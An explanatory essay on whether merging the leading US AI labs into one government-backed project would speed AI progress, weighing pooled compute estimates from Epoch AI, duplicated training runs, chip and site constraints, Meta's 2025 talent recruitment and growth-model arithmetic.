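# Would merging the leading AI labs speed up AI progress? Pooled compute, researchers and data

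## The proposal to merge the leading AI labs

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models. Most belong to American firms: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose lab is Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. The labs are rivals, each with its own data centres, researchers and unpublished methods, and each spends some of its effort rediscovering what another lab already knows. Since 2024, several writers have asked whether the US government will, or should, replace this arrangement with a merged project, meaning a single organisation, formed by the government, that takes over the computing power, staff and data of several labs.

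People who favour a merger mostly argue for it on grounds of national security or safety. Some also expect it to speed up AI progress, while some critics expect it to slow progress down. The dispute over pace is separate from the dispute over safety, since someone could favour a merger because they expect it to slow progress.

### Who has proposed it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the proposal in 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at all intellectual work). He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a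 secure site. He thought a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, was more likely than literal nationalisation.

Aschenbrenner offers the merger mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option. Most of his reasons concern espionage, the chain of command and safety. He raises speed when discussing the race with authoritarian states, for which he says the West should "bring together our best scientists, use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). He does not estimate how much a merger would speed up progress. In *Situational Awareness* he also concedes that building a merged lab that works will take time, which is partly why he wants the government to start a couple of years early.

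Later that year the idea of a national project reached Congress in a weaker form. The first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, named after the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, voted for the report. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners a few months later, described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China. The recommendation calls for multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating", the top priority class in the system that moves defence orders to the front of suppliers' queues. It does not call for the labs to merge, and such a programme could fund five rival labs as easily as one. *The Manhattan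 Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticises such labels, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They use "centralising" to mean either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, though only a merger would pool resources. They accept that combining all Western compute would, taken alone, speed up American development. They weigh this against more bureaucracy, less innovation because there would be fewer projects, and possible Chinese attempts to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. They do not say which effect is larger, and they list the question among their uncertainties. Their tentative verdict that centralising is "probably net bad" rests on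 the concentration of power and has little to do with pace.

Forethought also considers the claim that economies of scale will eventually force a merger as training grows more expensive. Hadshar and Davidson answer that rising costs would mean fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A single project might still be cheaper, but competition might add enough innovation to justify the extra expense.

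Some readers who replied to the analysis online thought it too favourable to centralisation. One called a large slowdown the most important consideration and cited nuclear fusion as a precedent, saying that people learned quickly from the many projects of the 1960s, but progress became very slow after the field centralised. Another reader objected that fusion needed better magnets and materials, so the difficulty more likely caused the centralisation than resulted from it. Supporters of the first critic replied that the camp that wanted ever larger reactors of one design won the funding for half a century, and nobody found out whether other designs would have needed such scale. Their claim is hard to test because nobody built the alternative reactors.

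Another reply argued that management made a merger more likely to slow progress. A lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, code, data and which experiments to run, and a badly run lab with ten times the budget can still fall behind a good one. With several labs, the best-run one sets the pace, whereas progress under a single lab would depend on whatever management it happened to have. The effect could be sizeable. If management quality varied between labs along a bell curve, the best of five would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while a single project would on average be at the mean. A government could put the best lab's managers in charge if it could identify them and they agreed to stay. One of the note's two authors tentatively agreed that a merger would more likely slow progress. They could imagine changing their mind if a central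 project turned out to have a lot more compute, but nobody in the exchange had a figure for how much more it would have.

### The position in December 2026

The leading American labs are still separate companies. Talk of government ownership has grown considerably in 2026, but most of the proposals concern money and control and would not pool the labs' compute, researchers or data.

In June, President Trump said he was open to partial public ownership of AI companies, an idea that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders also supports (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the same prospect. A month later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly floating a plan for leading AI companies to give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants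 all AI companies to give the US government*). Such a plan would leave the same number of labs, as separate from each other as before. At the end of October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) went further, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Opponents have also organised. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer makes their case and notes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control.

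Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a different proposal in Congress, a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

The government has taken a lighter approach than any of these. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation. The companies are to check themselves at four levels, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and the text refers only vaguely to future laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants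 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. The signatories share no chips, staff or data under it, so it is not a step towards the merger Aschenbrenner predicted, though the period he gave for that merger has not ended.

Other ways out of the current race are under discussion. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman has told employees about three that the industry has considered. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", which would leave only one project running, even though no labs had merged. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, by contrast, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so know-how spreads while the organisations stay separate.

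### What the labs would be pooling

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model is good at predicting text and, later, at carrying out tasks. Making a better model requires compute, researchers, data and know-how.

Compute is computing power. The basic unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. Because labs own different kinds of chip, analysts often convert a lab's stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. A lab uses its chips in three ways:

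- **Experiments.** Researchers try ideas out, usually on small models, to find which are worth using in a large one. Most ideas fail.
- **Final training runs.** These produce the models that the lab releases. A final run can tie up a large cluster for months.
- **Inference.** This means running finished models, for paying customers or for the lab's own work. AI systems now do much of the labs' programming, so some inference is itself a research input.

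A merged project could train on the chips that now run models for customers only if it stopped using those chips to serve them.

Researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. The improved methods they find, which give the same capability for less compute, are known as algorithmic progress. The labs hold largely the same text and code from the internet, but their human-feedback data and interaction data differ. Human-feedback data is people's judgments of a model's outputs, which a lab collects for training. Interaction data records how users work with a product, including which outputs they accept, correct or reject.

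Know-how is everything a lab has learned about developing AI, from better training recipes to which promising ideas don't work. Much of what one lab discovers reaches the others after a delay through know-how diffusion, as researchers change jobs, publish papers and study rivals' products.

### One-off gains and lasting gains

"Faster progress" can mean either a one-off gain, where progress jumps ahead and then continues at the old rate, or a lasting gain, where the rate itself rises.

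A lab's effective compute is the compute in its largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and a model's capability rises with it. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute at the leading lab grows tenfold a year, and that a merger triples the compute in its largest training run overnight. The merged project jumps ahead by log 3 ÷ log 10 = 0.48 years, or a little under six months. If its effective compute then keeps growing tenfold a year, the project stays that far ahead of where the leading lab would have been. The lead is smaller when growth is faster. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, the same tripling would put the project about three months ahead.

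A different merger might add no compute to the largest run but make progress 20% faster, so that each year brings what would have taken 1.2 years. After one year, the project would be only 0.2 years ahead of where it would have been without the merger, well short of the first merger's lead. Its lead would match the first merger's after 2.4 years and reach a full year after five.

By the same calculation, a merger that triples compute but slows progress by 20%, through bureaucracy or fewer new ideas, would be ahead of separate labs for its first 2.4 years and then fall further and further behind. Supporters and critics could therefore both be right about how a merger affects progress and still disagree about the result, because they have different dates in mind. Someone who expects AGI within two years would care almost entirely about the initial gain from the extra compute.

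More compute for experiments should speed up the search for better methods, but the boost would probably fade. Researchers run their most promising experiments first, so doubling the number of experiments yields less than double the discoveries. Discoveries also usually get harder as the easy ones run out.

### The arguments about pace

Government ownership would have effects of its own. Procurement rules could delay purchases, emergency powers could hurry them along, and security clearances could keep foreign researchers out. None of this depends on a merger. A DX rating can go to the suppliers of five separate labs, and private companies can merge without the state. The case for pooling has to stand on what happens when the labs' resources come together, and it comes down to four claims:

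1. **Bigger training runs.** A merged project could put several labs' clusters behind one model. This is a one-off gain, since once every cluster is in the pool there are no more to add, and growth depends again on how fast anyone can build data centres. How big the jump would be is an empirical matter, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated the size of run that a national project could afford.
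2. **More researchers on one problem.** The best people from each lab could work together on whatever is holding progress back. That might raise the rate for some time, provided they are short of talent and not of chips to test their ideas on.
3. **More data.** The project would hold every lab's human-feedback and interaction data. Most of this gain comes at once, when the archives combine, though a model with all the users would also go on learning from more of them.
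4. **No duplicated work.** Rivals that keep secrets solve the same problems several times over. A merged project could solve each one once and put the spare people and chips on something new, for as long as the duplication would otherwise have lasted.

Critics reply first that it would take time, work and staff to make the merged organisations and their systems operate as one. The labs have written their software for different chips and built up separate code, tools and habits, and some researchers would leave rather than move. This loss would happen only once, but so would the gain from merging, and the loss would offset that gain. In the example above, a six-month standstill would cancel the whole gain from tripling the compute.

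Know-how spreads between labs, which weakens the claims about pooling researchers and avoiding duplicated work. If a discovery at one lab reaches its rivals within a few months anyway, a merger saves only those months. The gain then depends largely on how long the delay is and whether the discoveries that spread slowly are the important ones.

The loss of parallel research paths would last longest. When nobody knows which approach to a problem will work, trying several raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each approach has a 30% chance of success and they fail independently, that chance is 83% with five approaches and 51% with two. A merged project could in principle fund all five, with better information about each than separate rivals have, but the critics doubt that it would. Separate labs keep unfashionable approaches alive because no one has the authority to cancel them all,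 whereas the director of a single project could put most of the budget into a favoured approach.

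## Pooling compute: Epoch AI's estimate for a national AI project

Bigger training runs are the easiest of the four claims for a merger to quantify. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the US government could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) by the end of 2027 if it gathered the country's private AI compute into one project and spent on the scale of the Apollo programme. That would be 500 times larger than the largest run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, which took about 4e26 FLOP. They describe this as an acceleration of two years. They looked mainly at chips and power, and assumed the project would have money and political support.

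### From Apollo's budget to a training run

At the peak of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8% of US GDP, which would now be about $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho suppose that the project spends this much in each of three years, with 80% going on hardware. A dollar spent on H100s bought 2.2e10 FLOP per second, and they expect chips to become 30% better value each year. The project's total speed is then:

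0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 = 1.7e22 FLOP per second

That is about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes the chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of peak speed, then doubles the result because chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. This gives 1.2e29 FLOP.

Epoch AI's second method starts from Nvidia's sales. They value the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and project further purchases averaging about $230 billion a year, which adds up to 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimate that a 100-day run on these chips would perform about 3e29 FLOP. Under the first method's assumptions about speed, the same chips would perform 1.8e29 FLOP. The headline figure of 2e29 lies between the two results.

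Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought this was feasible even at one location, because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to put the project first in the queue.

The 7.4 GW estimate now looks much too low. OpenAI was running about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and at that efficiency 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 30 GW. Newer chips would help, but even a pool entirely of Nvidia's GB200s would need about 22 GW. Berg and Ho list 40% utilisation among the assumptions behind their power figure, which may explain much of the gap, because a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic still draws most of its maximum power. Without that discount, their figure would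 be about 18 GW. A project could find that much power across many sites, but is unlikely to find it at a single site.

### How much of the two years comes from merging

Berg and Ho note that the $244 billion is in line with the trend in Nvidia's American sales, so companies were already on course to buy about as many chips between them. Most of the acceleration in this estimate therefore has to come from how the project uses the chips.

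As a rough reconstruction, if the largest run had grown fourfold a year from Grok 3's size in early 2025, it would have reached about 2e28 FLOP by the end of 2027. The project's run would be ten times that size, which equals 1.7 years of growth at that rate and is close to the two years Berg and Ho give. They attribute a factor of four to five, or about one year, to consolidation alone. The remaining factor of about two comes from giving every chip to one run for 100 days, which no lab does because each has customers to serve and experiments to run.

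The $244 billion of new money would add less now that AI spending has grown. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. Another $244 billion would increase that by roughly a quarter. Even a quarter more chips would equal only about two months of growth at a fourfold annual rate, and the money would probably buy fewer, since chips are scarce and the price of renting them rose about 30% in early 2026. Hutcheson (2026) also concludes from Anthropic's expansion, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A merged project would therefore have to gain mainly from pooling existing compute.

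### The size of the pool

Berg and Ho write in a note that merging would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five if the project kept the usual ratio between its total stock of chips and its largest run. They do not list the labs behind this number, but we can check it against newer figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five labs was using at the end of 2025. The chip types in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). TPUs are Google's AI chips, and Trainium chips are Amazon's.

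| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | TPU, some Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Nvidia, some AMD |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Nvidia |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | |

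The five together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the leading lab's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a jump of 3.5 times is worth

ln 3.5 ÷ ln 4 = 0.9 years

of growth, once. This is a little less than Berg and Ho's figure.

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies use the same kinds of chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI describes its guess at the Meta lab's share as "vibe-sy". But the result does not depend much on these guesses. If DeepMind's compute were at the top of its estimated range, DeepMind would be the largest lab, the pool would be 2.8 times as large as its compute, and the gain would fall to about nine months. The gain would be at most ln 5 ÷ ln 4, or 1.2 years, if all five labs were the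 same size.

Lab-by-lab estimates for the end of 2026 do not exist yet, but Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) compares this growth with OpenAI's threefold a year. Drawing on The Information, the commentator Michael Parekh puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026 and 9.5 GW in 2027 (*AI*, newsletter, 2026). If Anthropic drew level with OpenAI and the other labs kept their sizes relative to OpenAI, the pooled compute would be 3.8 times the largest lab's and the gain would be just under a year.

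The totals have changed much faster than the ratio. If the five labs' combined compute quadruples in 2026, they will end the year with about 24.5 million H100-equivalents, close to what Berg and Ho expected a national project to assemble by the end of 2027.

A government could also take all the working chips that Google and Meta use for other purposes, which would bring the pool to about five times OpenAI's compute. That figure is somewhat too high because Anthropic already rents some of Google's chips. The extra gain would be about three months, but the project would have to cut off Google's cloud customers and switch off the recommendation systems that support both companies' advertising.

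A year of growth in compute also produces less than a year of AI progress, because methods improve at the same time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier illustration, pooling 3.5 times as much compute as the largest lab has is equivalent to 0.54 years of progress (log 3.5 ÷ log 10), or about six and a half months.

### Labs already have more compute than their final runs use

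With all the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could in principle have done about 1.2e28 FLOP in 100 days, on Berg and Ho's assumptions about speed. That is 30 times the compute used to train Grok 3. Anthropic could have done about 8e27 FLOP, enough for 80 training runs of 1e26 FLOP each. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, which cites Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

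The compute used in frontier training runs used to grow about 4.2 times a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, but OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Growth in training runs has slowed while companies have kept building data centres, which Epoch AI thinks could let run sizes come back "with a vengeance". It is hard to tell whether they have, because there has been little data on closed models since early 2025. Grok 3 may no longer hold the record for training compute, but there is no reliable figure for a successor.

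The labs are thus not training the largest models they could, and a bigger pool of compute would not by itself change that. A larger model takes more computing power to run each time someone uses it, and chips used for one very large training run cannot test ideas or serve customers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points to reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks such as science problems and coding. If a lab already has better uses for additional chips than a bigger final training run, it would probably still have them after a merger.

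This weakens the case for pooling but doesn't defeat it. A project with 3.5 times the compute could do 3.5 times as much of everything, including final runs, experiments and reinforcement learning. The 0.9 years is a reasonable measure of that gain if the project divides its compute roughly as the labs do. But the leading lab has not already hit a ceiling that a merger would remove.

### What ending duplicated final runs would free

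A merged project could free compute by training one set of models instead of the five sets that five labs now train. If the labs are equal in size and each uses a share *s* of its compute for final runs, one set takes *s*/5 of the pooled compute, so the merger frees *s* − *s*/5 = 4*s*/5. If the labs have the sizes in the table and the project does only OpenAI's runs, the merger frees slightly less, 0.72*s*.

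The best evidence on *s* is in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They compare three companies' spending on R&D compute, meaning all compute except what is used to serve customers, with the estimated cost of training the models they released. For OpenAI, they use an earlier Epoch AI breakdown of 2024 spending, which estimates the cost of the training runs behind models published from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The R&D figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they filed before going public.

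The last column of the table below uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, as set out in Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). In the model, the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. At OpenAI, for example, experiments and other research would go from 90.4% to 98.1% of R&D compute. That 8.5% increase would multiply the pace of software progress by 1.085 to the power 0.45, or about 1.04.

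| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs (*s*) | Freed by merging five such labs (4*s*/5) | Faster software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 7.7% | 4% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 9.8% | 5% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 18.1% | 10% |

OpenAI is the only frontier lab of the three, so its row is the most relevant. A 4% increase in pace adds about two weeks of software progress a year, a lasting but small gain.

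These shares are rough. MiniMax's share, for instance, falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Spending is the better measure here because a merger would free chip time, and an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one. The OpenAI figure is two years old, but the small Claude runs suggest that *s* has not risen much at Anthropic. At ordinary utilisation, a run of 1e26 FLOP takes roughly 1% or less of the chip time that Anthropic's end-2025 stock provides in a year.

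The saving and the bigger run also draw on the same chips. Five equal labs that merge can train one model with five times the compute, train one of the old size and free 4*s*/5 of their combined compute for research, or do something in between. Adding the two gains together in full therefore counts some chips twice.

About nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute went to things other than final training runs, so any larger saving must come from that share. Greenblatt's formula implies that a lab with 3.5 times the R&D compute and the same staff would make software progress 1.76 times as fast. This is an upper limit for a merger, because the leading lab already learns from its rivals' experiments and would gain less from their chips than the formula implies.

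### Customers

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training. If a merged project took over the labs' customers along with their chips, it would have perhaps half its compute left for R&D. That would not change the 0.9-year estimate much, because OpenAI also has to set aside half its compute for inference, so the ratio of the pool's R&D compute to the largest lab's stays about the same.

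A project that stopped serving all customers could use all 6.1 million H100-equivalents for R&D. This is seven times the roughly 870,000 that OpenAI uses for R&D, a gain equal to 1.4 years of growth. But about half a year of that gain doesn't depend on merging, because OpenAI could double its own R&D compute by closing ChatGPT.

It does not do so, because customers pay for the chips. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to its stock market prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A government that shut off that revenue would have to replace it every year to keep the buildout going, and that money would not buy extra chips.

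### Scattered sites

A merger would not enlarge any data centre, so the project's largest site would at first be the largest one that any of the labs already had. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. New construction drives that growth. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) describes the two labs seeking facilities of 20 to 30 MW because the giant ones are late. At the efficiency of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, a 30 MW site would hold about 24,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1.4% of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025.

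Training one model across several sites is possible but awkward. Usually, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites then exchange their proposed adjustments to keep the copies identical. For a model of a trillion numbers stored in two bytes each, one exchange moves at least 2 terabytes. Moving 2 terabytes takes 16 seconds over a link carrying a trillion bits a second, and the chips may sit idle during that time. If the sites exchange adjustments less often, say once every hundred steps, the delay hardly matters, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

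Distance between sites doesn't hinder most of a lab's work. Experiments are usually small enough for one site, and inference can happen anywhere. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute is used to have the model attempt tasks, which separate sites can do before sending back the results. Distance mainly limits the single huge training run that Berg and Ho imagined, and the labs have little use for one at present. One campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In 100 days it could do 3e27 FLOP, eight times as much as was used to train Grok 3.

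### Different chips

The pool would contain at least four chip families. Software tuned for one runs slowly or not at all on another, because each has its own memory layout, networking and low-level instructions. Slight differences in how chips round numbers can also cause problems when two types are used for the same model.

If a final run had to use only Nvidia chips, most of Anthropic's and DeepMind's compute could not be used. OpenAI's and xAI's chips, plus about 80% of Meta's (assuming Meta's lab has the same mix of chips as the whole company), come to 3.2 million H100-equivalents, or 1.8 times OpenAI's own stock. The gain falls from 0.9 years to 0.4 years. This estimate is slightly low because it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Anthropic and DeepMind use.

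As with distance, the loss is smaller for everything else, since a project can send each job to the chips that suit it. Anthropic already does this with software that divides its work among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips from several cloud companies. The software took "years of significant investment to build", according to Forlini's account of the prospectus. A merged project would inherit it but would still have to adapt the other labs' code, on top of the general work of joining their software.

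### Trial runs in sequence

Some steps take time however many chips a project has. Before a large run, a lab does a series of smaller ones to check that its methods still work at greater scale, and each depends on the results of the one before. Berg and Ho describe this as a weakness of their estimate, and suggest it may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and more effort than expected. If a project scaled up tenfold at a time, going from Grok 3 to a run 500 times larger would take three rounds, or most of a year at 100 days each.

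Consolidation alone raises compute by a factor of 3.5, equal to 11 months of ordinary growth. One round of trials might be enough for an increase of that size. The delay would be a few months at most, but it would offset part of the 11-month gain.

### Rivals already rent each other compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies, several of which, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with them in AI. This rental market already moves chips from labs with less use for them to labs with more, which is part of what a merger would do.

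The clearest case is Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its own models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page puts the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW, with three kinds of Nvidia chip. By spring 2026, xAI had become part of SpaceX and had a second, larger site, Colossus 2. Anthropic, meanwhile, had too little compute. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had planned for tenfold growth but that first-quarter revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1.

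Anthropic expected to have the capacity within the month. It planned to use it for paying subscribers, according to the announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. The rent, which also covers part of Colossus 2, is up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, and You suspects it includes a large premium. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese news report that draws on The Information. By October, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX had grown to be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and Google was renting from SpaceX too.

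By the end-2025 estimates, the handover of Colossus 1 took 45% of xAI's compute and added 23% to Anthropic's, or just under two months of growth for Anthropic. It took weeks, and nobody had to merge staff or code. A government project would have trouble moving chips faster.

A merger could pool compute that the rental market does not. A lab rents out only the chips it values less than the rent, and xAI kept most of Colossus 2 for itself. No lab will lend a rival its best cluster to train a better model than its own, but a merged project could order it to.

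But renting also reduces the potential gain from a merger if it lets the largest lab build up a greater share of the labs' compute. You expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's compute over the next few years, as their revenue lets them outbid other users. If one lab held half of the five labs' total, merging them would only double its compute, which is equivalent to six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

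## Pooling researchers: Meta's 2025 recruitment from rival labs

A merged project would also bring the labs' researchers together. The closest thing to a trial of this began in summer 2025, when Meta hired researchers from several rivals and put them in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Meta had fallen behind rival labs. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 after at least two delays, and the model was poorly received. According to *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then searched research papers for the most-cited authors and interviewed candidates himself.

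### Who came, and what followed

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels training data. The deal also brought Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to run the new division. Zuckerberg's memo announcing the division listed 11 other recruits: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware start-up. Four of the OpenAI researchers agreed to join on the same Friday (Gurman and Wagner, 2025). Some of the recruits had worked on models including GPT-4, o3 and Gemini, according to The Decoder. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* later counted at least 16 recruited scientists and engineers, ten of them from OpenAI.

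OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). He also said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Days after launching Meta Superintelligence Labs, Zuckerberg pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, Reuters reported. In a memo, he set the aim of getting "to the frontier in the next year or so".

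The division was unstable in its first months. Meta split it into four groups in August, and two recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the group with most of the new hires. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's older research lab, left at the end of the year to start a company. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

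None of this put Meta in the lead. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It lists six models that set records on the index between August 2025 and early March 2026, five from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. By November 2026 Anthropic had taken the lead on the ECI, according to the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*.

Star researchers, money and about a million H100-equivalents were together not enough for Meta to overtake the leaders in a year and a half. This is slightly more informative than success would have been, since nobody could have told whether the researchers or the new data centres were responsible for it. But Meta started from behind, so the researchers may still have sped up its progress. OpenAI's five records also suggest that a lab can lose ten researchers and keep its lead, though work on the first of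 those models had begun before they left.

A merger would bring in whole teams with their code and internal tools, whereas Meta's recruits left their colleagues, code and tools behind. But everyone who joined Meta chose to, while a merged project would start with many people who had turned down such offers.

### Why four times the staff does not mean four times the progress

Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random to test. A hundred researchers would test about 63 different ideas, because some ideas would be picked more than once. Four hundred would test about 98. The larger group has four times the staff but covers only 1.55 times as many ideas.

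A manager can prevent some of this by assigning the work, but coordination also gets harder as the group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 40 people form 780. Some research also has to happen in order, so extra staff cannot start the second step until someone has finished the first.

Growth economists put all of this into one exponent, λ (lambda). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the standard model, which Charles Jones published in 1995, to AI. In it, A is the efficiency of a lab's methods and L is the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, the rate of progress is:

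growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

Doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1. The other exponent, β, reflects how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve.

If four equal labs share nothing and λ is 0.5, merging them gives four times the labour of any one lab and doubles the rate of progress, since 4^0.5 = 2. But labs learn a good deal from each other. If each lab already benefits from a fraction *s* of its three rivals' research, it has the equivalent of 1 + 3*s* labs' labour before the merger, so merging raises the rate by a factor of only (4 ÷ (1 + 3*s*))^λ.

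| | Nothing shared before | Half shared | 80% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| λ = 0.8 | 3.03 | 1.46 | 1.14 |

How much the labs already share therefore matters at least as much as λ. If they already share half, the doubling shrinks to a 26% gain.

The faster pace would not last either, because the project would use up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose research staff double every year, with or without a merger, and that the labs had shared nothing. With λ at 0.5, the merged project's methods would be about nine months ahead of a separate lab's after one year and 14 months ahead after two. The lead would never pass two years, since each lab would have quadrupled its staff by then anyway. In this model, λ affects how quickly the lead builds up but not its limit. Pooling researchers is therefore a one-off gain, like pooling chips,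 except that it arrives gradually.

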